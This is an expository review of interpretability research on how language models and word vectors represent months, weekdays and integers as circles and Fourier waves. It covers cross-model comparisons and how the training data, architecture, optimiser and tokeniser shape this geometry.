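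Translation symmetry predicts the order of the years but not this uneven spacing, since it requires all ten-year gaps to count the same. The unevenness may still come from the text, because people writing on the web around 2019 probably distinguished 1989 from 1999 more carefully than 1900 from 1910. Modell and colleagues did not check this by counting words. Calendar dates were spaced more regularly. In a text-embedding model from OpenAI, distance along the loop of dates from 1 January to 31 December correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between them. Their three-dimensional plots of Mistral 7B show the months and weekdays bending up and down as they go round, as they would if the theory's higher-frequency waves were present.

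Gupta and colleagues checked the order of the weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They averaged each day's representations over many sentences and found the shortest closed tour through the seven points, using all the dimensions. The tour followed calendar order in all three models. Seven points allow 360 closed tours, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In Llama, neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart on the ring, compared with 51 degrees for even spacing. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) plotted rings for both weekdays and months in the same Llama model.

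Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. They tested seven candidate shapes, including lines, circles and separate clusters, in small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each shape, they found the linear map into three dimensions that best reproduced the shape's distances, then measured the error on held-out examples. For dates in prompts such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", a circle or a close variant of it fitted best in all three families. For cities, a sphere fitted best in the three small models, but only narrowly. In Llama it scored 2.29, against 2.12 for the runner-up.

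Each of these fits compares one model with an ideal shape. The linear map can also squash or stretch the representations to improve the fit, so a good score shows that a model contains a circle up to a linear map. None of these studies directly compared the month Gram matrices of two language models with a correction for chance. The evidence that models share the calendar circle therefore consists of plots and separate fits from five families (GPT-2, Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen), mostly from models with fewer than ten billion parameters. This evidence is consistent, but it doesn't show how closely the models agree.

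### Do different texts share the statistic?

The explanation from shared statistics also needs the second premise, that different training texts have similar associations between the months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) provides the best measurement so far. Storan and colleagues counted words in text8, a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, whereas Karkada and colleagues had used 2.7 billion words. The gap between two months accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in their associations. Storan and colleagues then compared the predicted positions of the months with word vectors computed from the raw counts. On the first four components, the average cosine between the two was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month names were shuffled. A cosine of 1 would mean identical directions. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees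 apart on the yearly ring, where even spacing would be 30 degrees. On the weaker ring, which has two cycles per year, they were 66 degrees apart, where even spacing would be 60.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) reduced each line or paragraph to a list of the common words in it, ignoring their order and how far apart they were. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on these lists. According to Karkada and colleagues, the months formed a circle there too.

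But all three groups took their text from Wikipedia. Their results show that the month statistic holds when the sample size and counting method change, but not that newspapers, novels and internet forums share it. GPT-2 provides some indirect evidence that the statistic extends beyond Wikipedia. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), who introduced the model in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, removed Wikipedia's pages from its training text. GPT-2 must have learned the months from other web pages, although some of those may copy Wikipedia.

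Music is a clearer example of two very different collections with the same shape. Storan and colleagues found that in 371 chorales by Bach, the association between two chords depends mostly on their musical relation and hardly at all on the key. The chord vectors therefore form the circle of fifths, a ring in which C is next to G and G is next to D. Lahnala and colleagues had found the same ring in 2021 in vectors from about 89,000 popular songs.

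Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) found that large language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere when the prompt asks about closeness in the sky. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the seven models and found the predicted sequence of waves on a sphere, from coarse to fine, in five of them. In Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), the average cosine between the model's arrangement and the true sky was 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled names.

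Ordinary text doesn't contain this map. In text8, the correlation between two objects' association and their closeness in the sky was 0.01. Names like Leo and Cancer have other uses, which dominate the counts. Storan and colleagues also tried 24 astronomy books and found a significant correlation in four, between 0.22 and 0.45. About one would pass by chance, so most of the four correlations are probably genuine. All four books are guides for observers, who go through the sky region by region, and together they have less than a hundredth as many words as text8. Word vectors from these books matched the true sky with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 by chance. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much data of the same kind raised the match to the language model's level. That would be four to eight million words of star guides, which a large model could well have seen.

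So two texts can disagree completely about a set of words while the models still agree. The models need to share a body of specialist writing somewhere in their training collections, and a prompt that makes them draw on it. The second premise is then a claim about web-scale mixtures of text. That makes it easier to believe but harder to check, because the star guides would have little effect on word counts taken over a whole mixture.

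### Erasing the months' links with one another

Karkada and colleagues also tested what happens when the statistic is missing. In the Wikipedia table for 25,000 words, they set all 144 entries in the months' block to zero, the chance level. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months appear together, but deleting those sentences would also have changed the months' associations with other words, which here stayed intact. They then computed word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products came close to the erased associations.

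In this explanation, the time of year is a hidden variable behind both the months and other seasonal words. December stays near January because both appear with words like "ski", even if the table no longer links the two months directly. With only 1,000 dimensions, the vectors can't reproduce every entry in the table, including the zeros, so they keep the patterns shared by the most words.

A small invented case shows the effect. Suppose that a text contains nothing but a contrast between winter and summer. Two words from the same season have an association of 1 and two words from opposite seasons have −1. December and August are in the text along with some other seasonal words, half of them for each season. Now set the four entries for the two months to zero and give every word a vector with a single dimension. The best vectors still put December and August on opposite sides:

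| Other seasonal words | Inner product of December and August |
|---|---|
| **2** | −0.45 |
| **10** | −0.75 |
| **100** | −0.96 |

With 100 other words, the vectors restore almost all of the erased −1. The seasonal pattern then has an eigenvalue of about 102, and changing the four erased entries can move an eigenvalue by at most 2. The same reasoning applies to the twelve months, where the number of erased entries stays at 144 while the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves, and the gaps between them, grow with the number of seasonal words. A standard theorem limits how far a change to a matrix can turn its eigenvectors, and the limit shrinks as the gaps widen. The erasure therefore makes almost no difference to the leading components when the seasonal vocabulary is very large.

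Real text has many contrasts besides the seasons, such as singular and plural or male and female. Karkada and colleagues extended their model to include these, and the seasonal waves stayed separate from the other patterns. Their proof assumes that season and the other attributes influence the text independently.

Karkada and colleagues tested the account by varying which other words could help recover the circle of months. When the table held only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, with the entries pairing months with each other still set to zero, the months again formed a circle. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months were in no clear order. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of helper words, so four times as many halved it. They picked the most seasonal words using the calendar order, which is open to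 objection, but helper words drawn at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error, more slowly.

This makes the second premise easier to satisfy. Two texts may differ in how often they mention January with February and still lead to the same circle, as long as enough of their other words follow the seasons. Anyone who wanted to break the circle by editing the training text would therefore have to edit a lot of it. The experiment used only word vectors, so it doesn't show whether a transformer would make up for the missing co-occurrences in the same way.

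### What context and language change

A word count combines all the senses of a word, as it does with "Leo", so Storan and colleagues tried to count "may" only where it means the month. A language model can use context to separate the senses, as Gemma did with "May".

The arrangement stays mostly the same in other contexts. Gupta and colleagues took thousands of web page excerpts that end in the name of a weekday, and also tried the other six names in each excerpt. The representation of a single day varied between excerpts, with a typical scatter of 0.65 times the radius of the ring. Most of this variation was a shift shared by all seven days. Subtracting this shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the radius, and the ring kept its orientation.

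A question can change the shape of the figure as well as shift it. When Tiblias and colleagues followed the same kind of dates with "The only person born in spring is", the representations at the end of the prompt formed clusters instead of a circle in all three model families. The models therefore share a way of rearranging the dates for a task, which a table of word counts doesn't predict.

The ambiguity of month names like "May" also varies by language. In French, *mai* is only a month, but *mars* is both March and the planet. Translations of the same word can therefore have different associations, and these differences add up across a vocabulary. They became important in the late 2010s, when researchers tried to translate words without a dictionary by rotating one language's word vectors onto another's. This method depends on the two sets of vectors having nearly the same geometry.

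*On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) showed that word vectors from different languages often don't share the same geometry. Even the ten most frequent English words and their German translations formed different networks of nearest neighbours. Unsupervised dictionary induction did much worse on languages with rich systems of word endings, such as Finnish. It also did worse when the two texts came from different fields, or when different algorithms had produced the vectors. The result for different fields counts against the second premise in its general form, because it shows an effect of what people write about and not only of which language they write in.

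Part of the mismatch comes from poor training. In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) attributed most of the variation between language pairs to the amount of text and the length of training, and less to differences between the languages. Small collections of text give noisy counts, and the noise differs between collections. Both studies judged the match over general vocabulary, where a dozen calendar words have little effect on the result. If the hidden-variable account is right, the months should form much the same circle in Finnish as in English even though the two vocabularies as a whole match poorly, provided that there is enough text and that Finns write about the seasons.

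## Number representations across model families

The twelve months provide little to compare between models. The integers from 0 to 999 allow a larger test, and researchers have used scores as well as plots to compare how models represent them.

A language model splits text into **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed vector for each token, called its **input embedding**, before processing the context. Input embeddings are the part of a large model that most resembles word2vec vectors. Llama 3, OLMo 2 (from the Allen Institute for AI) and Phi 4 (from Microsoft) have a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, so each of these integers has its own input embedding.

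### Waves with decimal periods

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, lined up GPT-2 XL's embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 520 and measured how strongly they repeat at each period. For a period T, one multiplies the embedding e(n) of each number n by a cosine or a sine and adds up the results:

C = (1/√N) Σ e(n) cos(2πn/T)

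S = (1/√N) Σ e(n) sin(2πn/T)

N is how many numbers there are. The **power** at period T is the sum of the squared coordinates of C and S, and a peak in the power is a **Fourier spike**. GPT-2 XL had spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and other pretrained models had similar ones. Each of these periods is ten divided by a whole number. Dividing ten by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives the periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, and any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit is a constant plus waves with those periods.

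In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B as a line combined with four circles. Position on the line grows with the size of the number, while the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, 37, 38 and 47 have these angles:

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
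|---|---|---|---|---|
| **37** | 180° | 144° | 252° | 133° |
| **38** | 0° | 216° | 288° | 137° |
| **47** | 180° | 144° | 252° | 169° |

Because 37 and 47 both end in 7, they share the same point on each of the first three circles. If all the circles had a radius of 1 and we left out the line, 37 would be 0.62 from 47 but 2.40 from 38. In GPT-J, the circles with longer periods are larger, so numbers of similar size lie closer together than in this simplified version.

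To check whether GPT-J uses this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in an addition problem and then put the original number's representation back. Restoring the full representation raised the model's score for the original answer by 8.34, and restoring only the fitted line and circles raised it by 7.21. But on three of five other tasks, nine principal components worked better than the line and circles, so the representations may contain structure that the line and circles miss.

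The waves seem to come more from training on text than from practice at addition. Zhou and colleagues found none when they trained the same network only on addition. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) followed OLMo 2 7B through training and found that the geometry of numbers and months formed long before the model could work out steps such as "three months after March". Similarly, GPT-2 represents the months in a circle but fails at calendar problems.

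### Eight models from three families

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) measures how well the number embeddings of eight OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 models match. It uses representational similarity analysis to score each pair of models on numbers and, for comparison, on 1,000 random word pieces that all the models share. Numbers scored higher than word pieces in every pair, although some models, especially in the Phi family, matched the others less well.

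Representations of numbers are therefore more alike across models than those of vocabulary in general. But random word pieces have no common theme, so the comparison can't show whether numbers are more alike than other orderly sets, such as colours or units of measurement.

Štefánik and colleagues also ranked the waves in each model by strength. The 63 strongest frequencies (a frequency is one divided by a period) were the same in all the models. They chose 63 because it was the greatest length at which all the models' lists matched perfectly. The agreement is still far beyond chance, since a thousand numbers allow 500 different frequencies and two random lists of 63 would have about eight in common. The comparison ignores the order of the frequencies within the list and how strong each one is.

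Their other main test used a **sinusoidal probe**, a tool that Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) had introduced in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. An ordinary classifier needs examples of every class, so it can't identify a number that was missing from its training examples. The sinusoidal probe gets round this by giving every number a code made of waves. In the version by Štefánik and colleagues, the score for the number n is

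Σ a_j sin(φ_j + f_j n) z_j

Each z_j is a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates, and the probe chooses the n with the highest score. Fitting the probe sets these weights, along with the strength a_j, shift φ_j and frequency f_j of each wave. Since the waves are defined for every number, they also provide codes for numbers missing from the examples. These codes are useful only if the model's representations follow the same regular pattern. When Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, their probe's accuracy dropped to zero.

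Štefánik and colleagues fitted such probes to every layer of six models, using numbers in recipes, legal dates, medical codes and mathematical problems. Accuracy on numbers not used in the fitting was above 80 per cent in nearly all cases and above 90 per cent in most, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Most of the weak results came from the first and last layers. Probes fitted to ordinary prose also worked on bare arithmetic prompts, but those fitted to arithmetic prompts did not work well on prose.

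A probe fitted to one layer of Llama 3.2 1B worked on most of the model's other layers, except for the first and last. In all six models, a probe fitted to all but one layer was close to 100 per cent accurate on the remaining layer if it was a middle layer. This is partly because each transformer layer adds its output to a running total, which carries the number's representation forward.

A probe can also transfer between representations whose waves lie in different directions. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) describes a model in which a probe for the answers to additions also worked well for subtractions, and vice versa, even though the planes containing the waves for the two operations were only weakly aligned.

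Štefánik and colleagues also tried their probe on the months, fitting it to eleven names at a time and testing it on the twelfth. In each of the six models, it identified every month except January. They suspect the failure comes from the probe's formula, which has trouble with the first item of any list. This result adds OLMo 2 and Phi 4 to the model families with a wave-like arrangement of the months, at least up to a linear map.

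### Models that the comparison leaves out

Kadlčík and colleagues found one exception to the pattern, OLMo 2 32B. Its number embeddings barely resemble waves, and the sinusoidal probe performed poorly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong, compared with 0.21 per cent for OLMo 2 13B, so a model can add well without wave-like input embeddings. Štefánik and colleagues excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters because of hardware requirements, so their finding that waves are nearly universal does not cover OLMo 2 32B.

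Other families are missing because of how they split numbers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists the tokens that several models use. Its Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models split numbers into single digits, so they have no input embedding for 37 to compare with Llama's. Researchers can still compare the later layers, where the model has combined the digits.

### The same spikes with no model at all

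Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in a much wider range of systems. The spikes appeared in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in recurrent models such as Mamba and xLSTM, which update a running summary as they move through a text. They also appeared in word vectors from two older methods, GloVe and FastText, and in a plain list of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no model.

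The list has spikes because people favour round numbers. In *The compositional nature of number concepts*, Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025) counted the number words from 1 to 99 in books in six languages and found nearly the same profile in each. They estimated how much divisibility adds to the logarithm of a number's frequency, after allowing for the number's size. In English, divisibility by 10 added 1.13, by 5 added 0.40, by 3 added 0.13 and by 2 added 0.12. Divisibility by 7 made no detectable difference.

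Woodin, Winter and colleagues found the same preference for round numbers among 1.7 million numbers in British speech and writing (*Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, 2023). People round when they don't know the exact figure, when nobody needs it, or when giving it would seem pedantic.

Rounding to tens is enough to produce all the decimal spikes. Suppose that writers use multiples of ten five times as often as other numbers, and use all the others equally often. The relative frequencies from 0 onwards are then 5, nine 1s, another 5, and so on. A Fourier transform of this list has equally high spikes at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. But all numbers that don't end in 0 have the same frequency, so 3 can't be distinguished from 7 by frequency alone.

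This weakens the link between the spikes and the theory behind the month circle. That theory relies on PMI and M*, which correct for the frequency of each individual word. A spike that comes from those frequencies is evidence that the text influenced the model, but not that co-occurrence did.

### Two kinds of convergence

Fu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agreement between models. **Spectral convergence** means that different models have Fourier spikes at the same periods. **Geometric convergence** means that linear probes on different models can classify numbers by n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T. For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit.

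Two models can converge geometrically in this sense even if the distances between their groups of numbers differ. One model could place its ten groups in a ring from 0 to 9, while another placed every group equally far from all the others. A linear probe could sort the numbers into these groups perfectly in both models, even though their Gram matrices differed.

A theorem by Fu and colleagues shows why spikes don't guarantee that a probe will work. Group the N numbers by remainder and average the embeddings in each group. Let Φ be the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T − 1)/T. If T divides N, then

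Φ = N × the mean squared distance of the group averages from the overall average

The power therefore depends on where the group averages are, but not on how widely the members of each group scatter around them.

If Φ is zero, all the group averages coincide, and Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can do better than chance. This holds for logistic regression, the kind of probe they fit, but not for every linear rule. For example, if three even numbers are at −1, −1 and 2 on a line and three odd numbers are at 1, 1 and −2, both groups average 0, but a threshold at 0 still sorts four of the six correctly. Perfect sorting does require nonzero Φ, because if each group is entirely on its own side of a boundary, so is its average, and the averages must differ.

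The second half of the theorem concerns large spikes. For any amount of power, however large, there are embeddings with that much power on which the best linear classifier is only negligibly better than chance. The proof constructs them on a line, with two numbers A and B controlling the spacing:

e(n) = Ar + Bm

Here r is the remainder of n, and m counts the complete blocks of T numbers before n. Take the numbers from 0 to 7 with T = 2 and A = 1, so that e(n) = r + Bm:

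| B | Positions of 0, 2, 4, 6 | Positions of 1, 3, 5, 7 | Power at period 2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 2 | 8 of 8 correct |
| **2** | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2 | 5 of 8 correct |

In both rows, the positions of the even numbers add up to 4 less than those of the odd numbers. The power is the square of this difference divided by the count of numbers, or 16/8 = 2. When B is 0.1, a threshold at 0.65 separates even from odd. When B is 2, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and no threshold classifies more than five of the eight correctly. A threshold at 2.5, for example, is correct for 0, 2, 3, 5 and 7. With a thousand numbers arranged this way, the best threshold would classify 501 correctly.

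The second row has the same power at period 2 as the first, but no visible spike. With B = 2, the numbers are evenly spaced, and the power at the neighbouring frequency is 2.34, slightly higher than at period 2. Setting B to 1.2 produces a real spike, because the power at period 2 stays at 2 while the power at the neighbouring frequency drops to 0.84. This spike is just as uninformative, since the numbers still alternate and the best score is still 5 of 8.

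Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a probe can use any direction in which the groups separate. It will fail if the group averages differ mainly along directions in which the members of each group also vary a lot. The power doesn't measure this because it is summed over all the dimensions. Fu and colleagues found an example when they trained an LSTM, an older recurrent network, on the same text as a transformer. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its probes did no better than chance.

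### Which remainders models share

To compare probes for different remainders, Fu and colleagues used **Cohen's kappa** (κ), which corrects accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Expressed as a percentage, κ is 0 at chance and 100 for perfect sorting. They fitted probes to the embeddings of eight pretrained models and tested them on numbers left out of the fitting. Five of the models show how the results vary:

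| Model | Parameters | mod 2 | mod 3 | mod 7 | mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2** | 124 million | 99.4 | −3.5 | −9.4 | 99.9 |
| **Llama 3.2 1B** | 1.3 billion | 100.0 | 34.3 | −7.1 | 99.8 |
| **Mamba** | 2.8 billion | 99.8 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 99.9 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 8 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 671 billion | 100.0 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

Large pretrained models therefore have much more than the spikes found in a frequency list. All eight models distinguish even numbers from odd ones, and one last digit from another, almost perfectly. They differ on remainders that the last digit doesn't reveal. A probe for the remainder after division by 3 does no better than chance on GPT-2 but is nearly perfect on Llama 3 8B. Size explains only part of the difference, since Falcon-Mamba, with 7 billion parameters, scored 48.5 on this probe, about half the score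 of the smaller Mamba.

These models all represent the numbers from 0 to 999 with a common decimal structure, but some also have structure that others lack. A test of last digits alone would not detect this difference.

### Removing signals from the text

Spikes and separable digits could come from different features of the training text. To find out which features matter, Fu and colleagues trained a transformer with 300 million parameters several times, using the same network and training method each time. Across runs, they altered the training text, about 10 billion tokens of educational web text, or limited how much of it the model could use at once.

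In one version, the researchers replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other texts, in their original order, so a recipe might contain the numbers from a football report. This preserved sequences such as 10, 20, 30 but broke the links between numbers and the words around them. In another version, they left the text unchanged but prevented the model from using more than one number at a time, so each number kept its links to nearby words but lost its links to other numbers.

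The most drastic version replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is in the whole collection. The scores for last digits fell by very different amounts:

| Training condition | κ for last digits |
|---|---|
| **Original text** | 85.4 |
| **At most eight numbers at a time** | 77.2 |
| **At most two numbers at a time** | 53.0 |
| **One number at a time** | 45.0 |
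| **Numbers swapped between texts** | 28.8 |
| **Numbers resampled at random** | about 0 |

For last digits, a κ of 85.4 means the probe is right 87 per cent of the time, and a κ of 28.8 means 36 per cent. The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 hardly changed in any condition.

The clearest result comes from randomly resampling the numbers in the text. Any number can then appear in any place, so 37 and 38 differ systematically only in how often they occur. The spikes remained, so number frequencies are enough to produce them. Probe accuracy dropped to chance, so separable last digits require information about where each number occurs.

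That information comes from more than one source. Links to words alone give a κ of 45.0 and links among numbers alone give 28.8, compared with the original 85.4. Some of the useful context is very near the number. When Fu and colleagues cut the text into windows of two tokens, the score was 40.6, and it rose to 51.7 with eight tokens and 72.0 with 64. They don't identify the phrases responsible, but ordinals are a plausible example, since 21, 31 and 41 are followed by "st" and 22, 32 and 42 by "nd".

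Methods based on word-pair counts recovered part of the same structure. On the unaltered text, word2vec scored 29.3 and vectors built from positive PMI scored 27.1. The transformer did better than both even when it could use only one number at a time. Simple co-occurrence statistics therefore explain some of a larger model's geometry for numbers, but the model learns a good deal more from the same text.

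The difference also affected later learning. When Fu and colleagues trained both models further on addition, the one first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on the resampled text, although both started with the same spikes.

These experiments meet only half of the definition of data-determined geometry. Changing only the data changed the separation of last digits, but Fu and colleagues found that this separation also depends on the architecture and the optimiser, the method that adjusts a network's weights.

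### What shared spikes can prove

If two models have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, each model's average embedding differs between groups of numbers in a way that follows decimal notation. Both models may have learned only that people write round numbers more often, which is true of almost any large collection of text. Shared spikes alone don't show that either model separates numbers by last digit, or that the distances between numbers match in the two models.

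The 63 frequencies that Štefánik and colleagues found in every model are weaker evidence than they appear, because embeddings that reflected little besides how often each number occurs in text could share them too. Their probes are stronger evidence, since identifying hundreds of individual numbers requires more information than which ones are round. But they fitted a separate probe to each model, so the probes' success shows that the models have the same kind of pattern, while the distances between numbers could still differ from model to model. Only their similarity scores compare those distances directly, and the Phi models fit less well on that test.

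## What besides the data decides the geometry

Altering the training text changed how well a probe could sort number embeddings by last digit. Changing only the learner while keeping the text the same also changes that structure, so the text alone does not determine it.

### Different networks on the same text

Fu and colleagues trained four kinds of network, each with roughly 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, with the same token for each number. In the transformer, every position can draw directly on all earlier ones. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent networks that update their running summary of the text by a simple linear rule. The LSTM, the oldest of the four designs, has a more elaborate update rule. Fu and colleagues also compared two optimisers. AdamW adapts the step size for each weight separately, while the newer Muon adjusts each weight matrix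 as a whole.

The table gives κ for last digits, the probe's accuracy corrected for guessing:

| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| **Transformer** | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| **Gated DeltaNet** | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| **Mamba-2** | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| **LSTM** | not trained | near 0 |
| **LSTM with residual connections** | not trained | 39 |

Switching the transformer from Muon to AdamW lowered κ as much as cutting its training text into windows of 64 tokens, which had lowered it to 72.0. Mamba-2 did better with AdamW, so neither optimiser is better for every network. Fu and colleagues report one setting of each optimiser, so different learning rates might narrow or widen these gaps.

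The LSTM's failure is more striking. It had fewer parameters than the transformer, but size is probably not the reason, because a version with 4 layers did no worse than the one with 12. Adding **residual connections** raised the LSTM's κ to 85 for even and odd numbers and to 39 for last digits. These connections, which are standard in transformers, pass each layer's input on to the next layer along with what the layer has computed. Fu and colleagues were surprised by the improvement and give no mechanism for it.

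All of these networks had Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, whichever optimiser trained them. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled the spectrum of the number frequencies alone. The text also contained information about the contexts in which numbers appear, but the plain LSTM's embeddings captured little besides the frequencies. Word2vec, which has no stack of layers, did better than the plain LSTM on the same text, so a learner doesn't need to be deep to pick up some of the contextual signal.

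### How the numbers are cut up

Ordinary text mixes many influences on numbers, so Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on only addition problems, using two random starts for each optimiser. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, and the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, cut them into blocks of three digits. In the other, all numbers and sums were below 1,000, so each fitted into a single token.

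On the nine-digit problems, both optimisers produced the same spikes, and probes could sort numbers almost perfectly by their remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. On the three-digit problems, the geometry depended on the optimiser and the random start. Muon produced spikes at periods unrelated to ten. With AdamW, the model learned to solve new problems from only one of the two random starts. Last-digit probes stayed near chance in all the three-digit runs.

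The reason is carrying. To add 123,437 and 456,785, the model must output the tokens 580 and 222. The last blocks, 437 and 785, add up to 1,222, so the model has to drop the thousand and output the remainder. Every output token is likewise a remainder after division by 1,000. To get it right, the model must also get the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 right, because they all divide 1,000. These models also used the same table of vectors to read and write numbers, so this requirement applied directly to the embeddings.

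When a sum is below 1,000, no digit carries into another token. Taking the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,111 would leave the answer unchanged, so a geometry based on tens has no advantage on these problems. Many geometries solve them equally well, and which one a model learns depends on chance in training.

A further test changed only the tokeniser. On six-digit addition, a model learned the decimal structure when the tokeniser split numbers into blocks of three digits, but not when it gave most whole numbers a single token. The second tokeniser also needs up to a million tokens, each of which appears far less often in training, and this may have contributed to the failure.

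These results qualify the finding of Zhou and colleagues that a network trained only on addition has no waves. Addition can produce waves if the tokeniser forces the model to work with remainders. The results also make data and model harder to separate. The tokeniser does not change the text, but it determines which items the model can count, and so it changes the statistics that the model learns from.

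The way of writing numbers matters as well. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in three number bases:

| Base | Remainders that probes could read |
|---|---|
| **10** | 2, 5 and 10 |
| **15** | 3, 5 and 15 |
| **16** | none |

They explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. The remainders after division by 2 and by 5 determine a base-ten digit, so a network can split the problem into two smaller ones. For example, 7 is the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but base 16 can't be split because any two factors of 16 greater than 1 are both even.

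This may be right, but it doesn't explain why the base-16 model failed to learn to tell odd numbers from even ones, since two odd numbers add up to an even one in base 16 too. Bases 9 and 12 would be a good test, because 9 can't be split in the required way and 12 can. The experiment does establish that the periods depend on the notation, since the same quantities, added in the same way, led to different waves when the digits changed.

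### Which of many solutions training reaches

The three-digit problems had many equally good solutions, and so do most networks. A layer can stretch its representation in any direction if the next layer undoes the stretch. A circle of months and an ellipse then give the same loss on the data, so something in the training has to determine which one the network learns.

Shi and colleagues proved how this choice works in a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. Suppose the inputs are the twelve months, placed on a circle of radius 1. The encoder multiplies the horizontal coordinate by e, and the decoder multiplies the result by w. The reconstruction is perfect whenever ew = 1, whether e is 1 or 100.

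Under **gradient flow**, an idealised training process with infinitely small steps, e changes at a rate proportional to w, and w at the same rate proportional to e. As a result e² − w² never changes. If training starts with e = 2.2 and w = 0.2, the difference is 4.8 and stays 4.8. At the end w = 1/e, so

e² − 1/e² = 4.8, which gives e² = 5

and e is 2.24. If both weights for the vertical coordinate start at 0.2, their difference is zero and both end at 1. The months then lie on an ellipse 2.24 times as wide as it is tall. A second run that starts with the two coordinates' weights exchanged ends with an ellipse that is taller than it is wide, and the centred kernel alignment (CKA) of the two runs is only 0.38. More data would not bring them together, because the shape was settled before training began.

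A small penalty on large weights, called **weight decay**, removes this freedom. Among all pairs with ew = 1, the sum e² + w² is smallest when both are 1, so every run ends with the circle. Starting from very small weights has nearly the same effect, because the difference between e² and w² is then close to zero.

Shi and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs matched closely on nearest neighbours, on distances or on CKA, however many examples they trained on. With weight decay or small starting weights, such matches became reliable from 4,096 examples. Under every training procedure, runs at these sample sizes reliably matched in the set of patterns across the inputs that their representations could express. For the months, that set would correspond to the plane of the ring, so the data would determine the plane and the training procedure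 would determine how far the ring was stretched within it.

Experiments by Shi and colleagues on image classifiers with a linear final stage only partly matched their predictions. They predicted that nearest neighbours would differ between runs trained without weight decay, but with 250,000 training images the neighbours matched in all 96 pairs of runs. They also expected small starting weights to work about as well as weight decay, which they did not. The mechanism did appear when they trained the final stage by gradient flow, as the imbalance between its weights made the distances in two runs differ more. The effect was modest, about half of the ordinary variation between pairs of runs.

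### Why noise in training can help

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so each step is slightly noisy. Ziyin and Chuang use this noise to prove that different deep linear networks come to share one representation. Solutions with the same average loss can differ in how large the gradients from individual examples are. Stochastic gradient descent tends to drift towards the solutions where the average squared size of these gradients is smallest, and in these networks all such solutions share one geometry.

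The two networks in the proof may receive their inputs in different forms. Suppose network A receives the months on a circle and network B receives them on an ellipse four times as wide as it is tall. Both must output the original circle, with the same amount of noise in each target coordinate. Both hidden layers end up holding a circle.

This agreement disappears under gradient flow because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the starting weights leave a permanent trace. But here it also disappears under weight decay. With weight decay and no noise from batches, a two-layer version of network B undoes the stretch in two equal steps, one per layer. After the first layer, the months still lie on an ellipse twice as wide as it is tall, while in network A they lie on a circle.

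The two results on weight decay are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Weight decay makes repeated runs on the same inputs agree, but when the inputs come in different forms, it preserves some of the difference. There is therefore no neutral setting in which the data alone determine the geometry.

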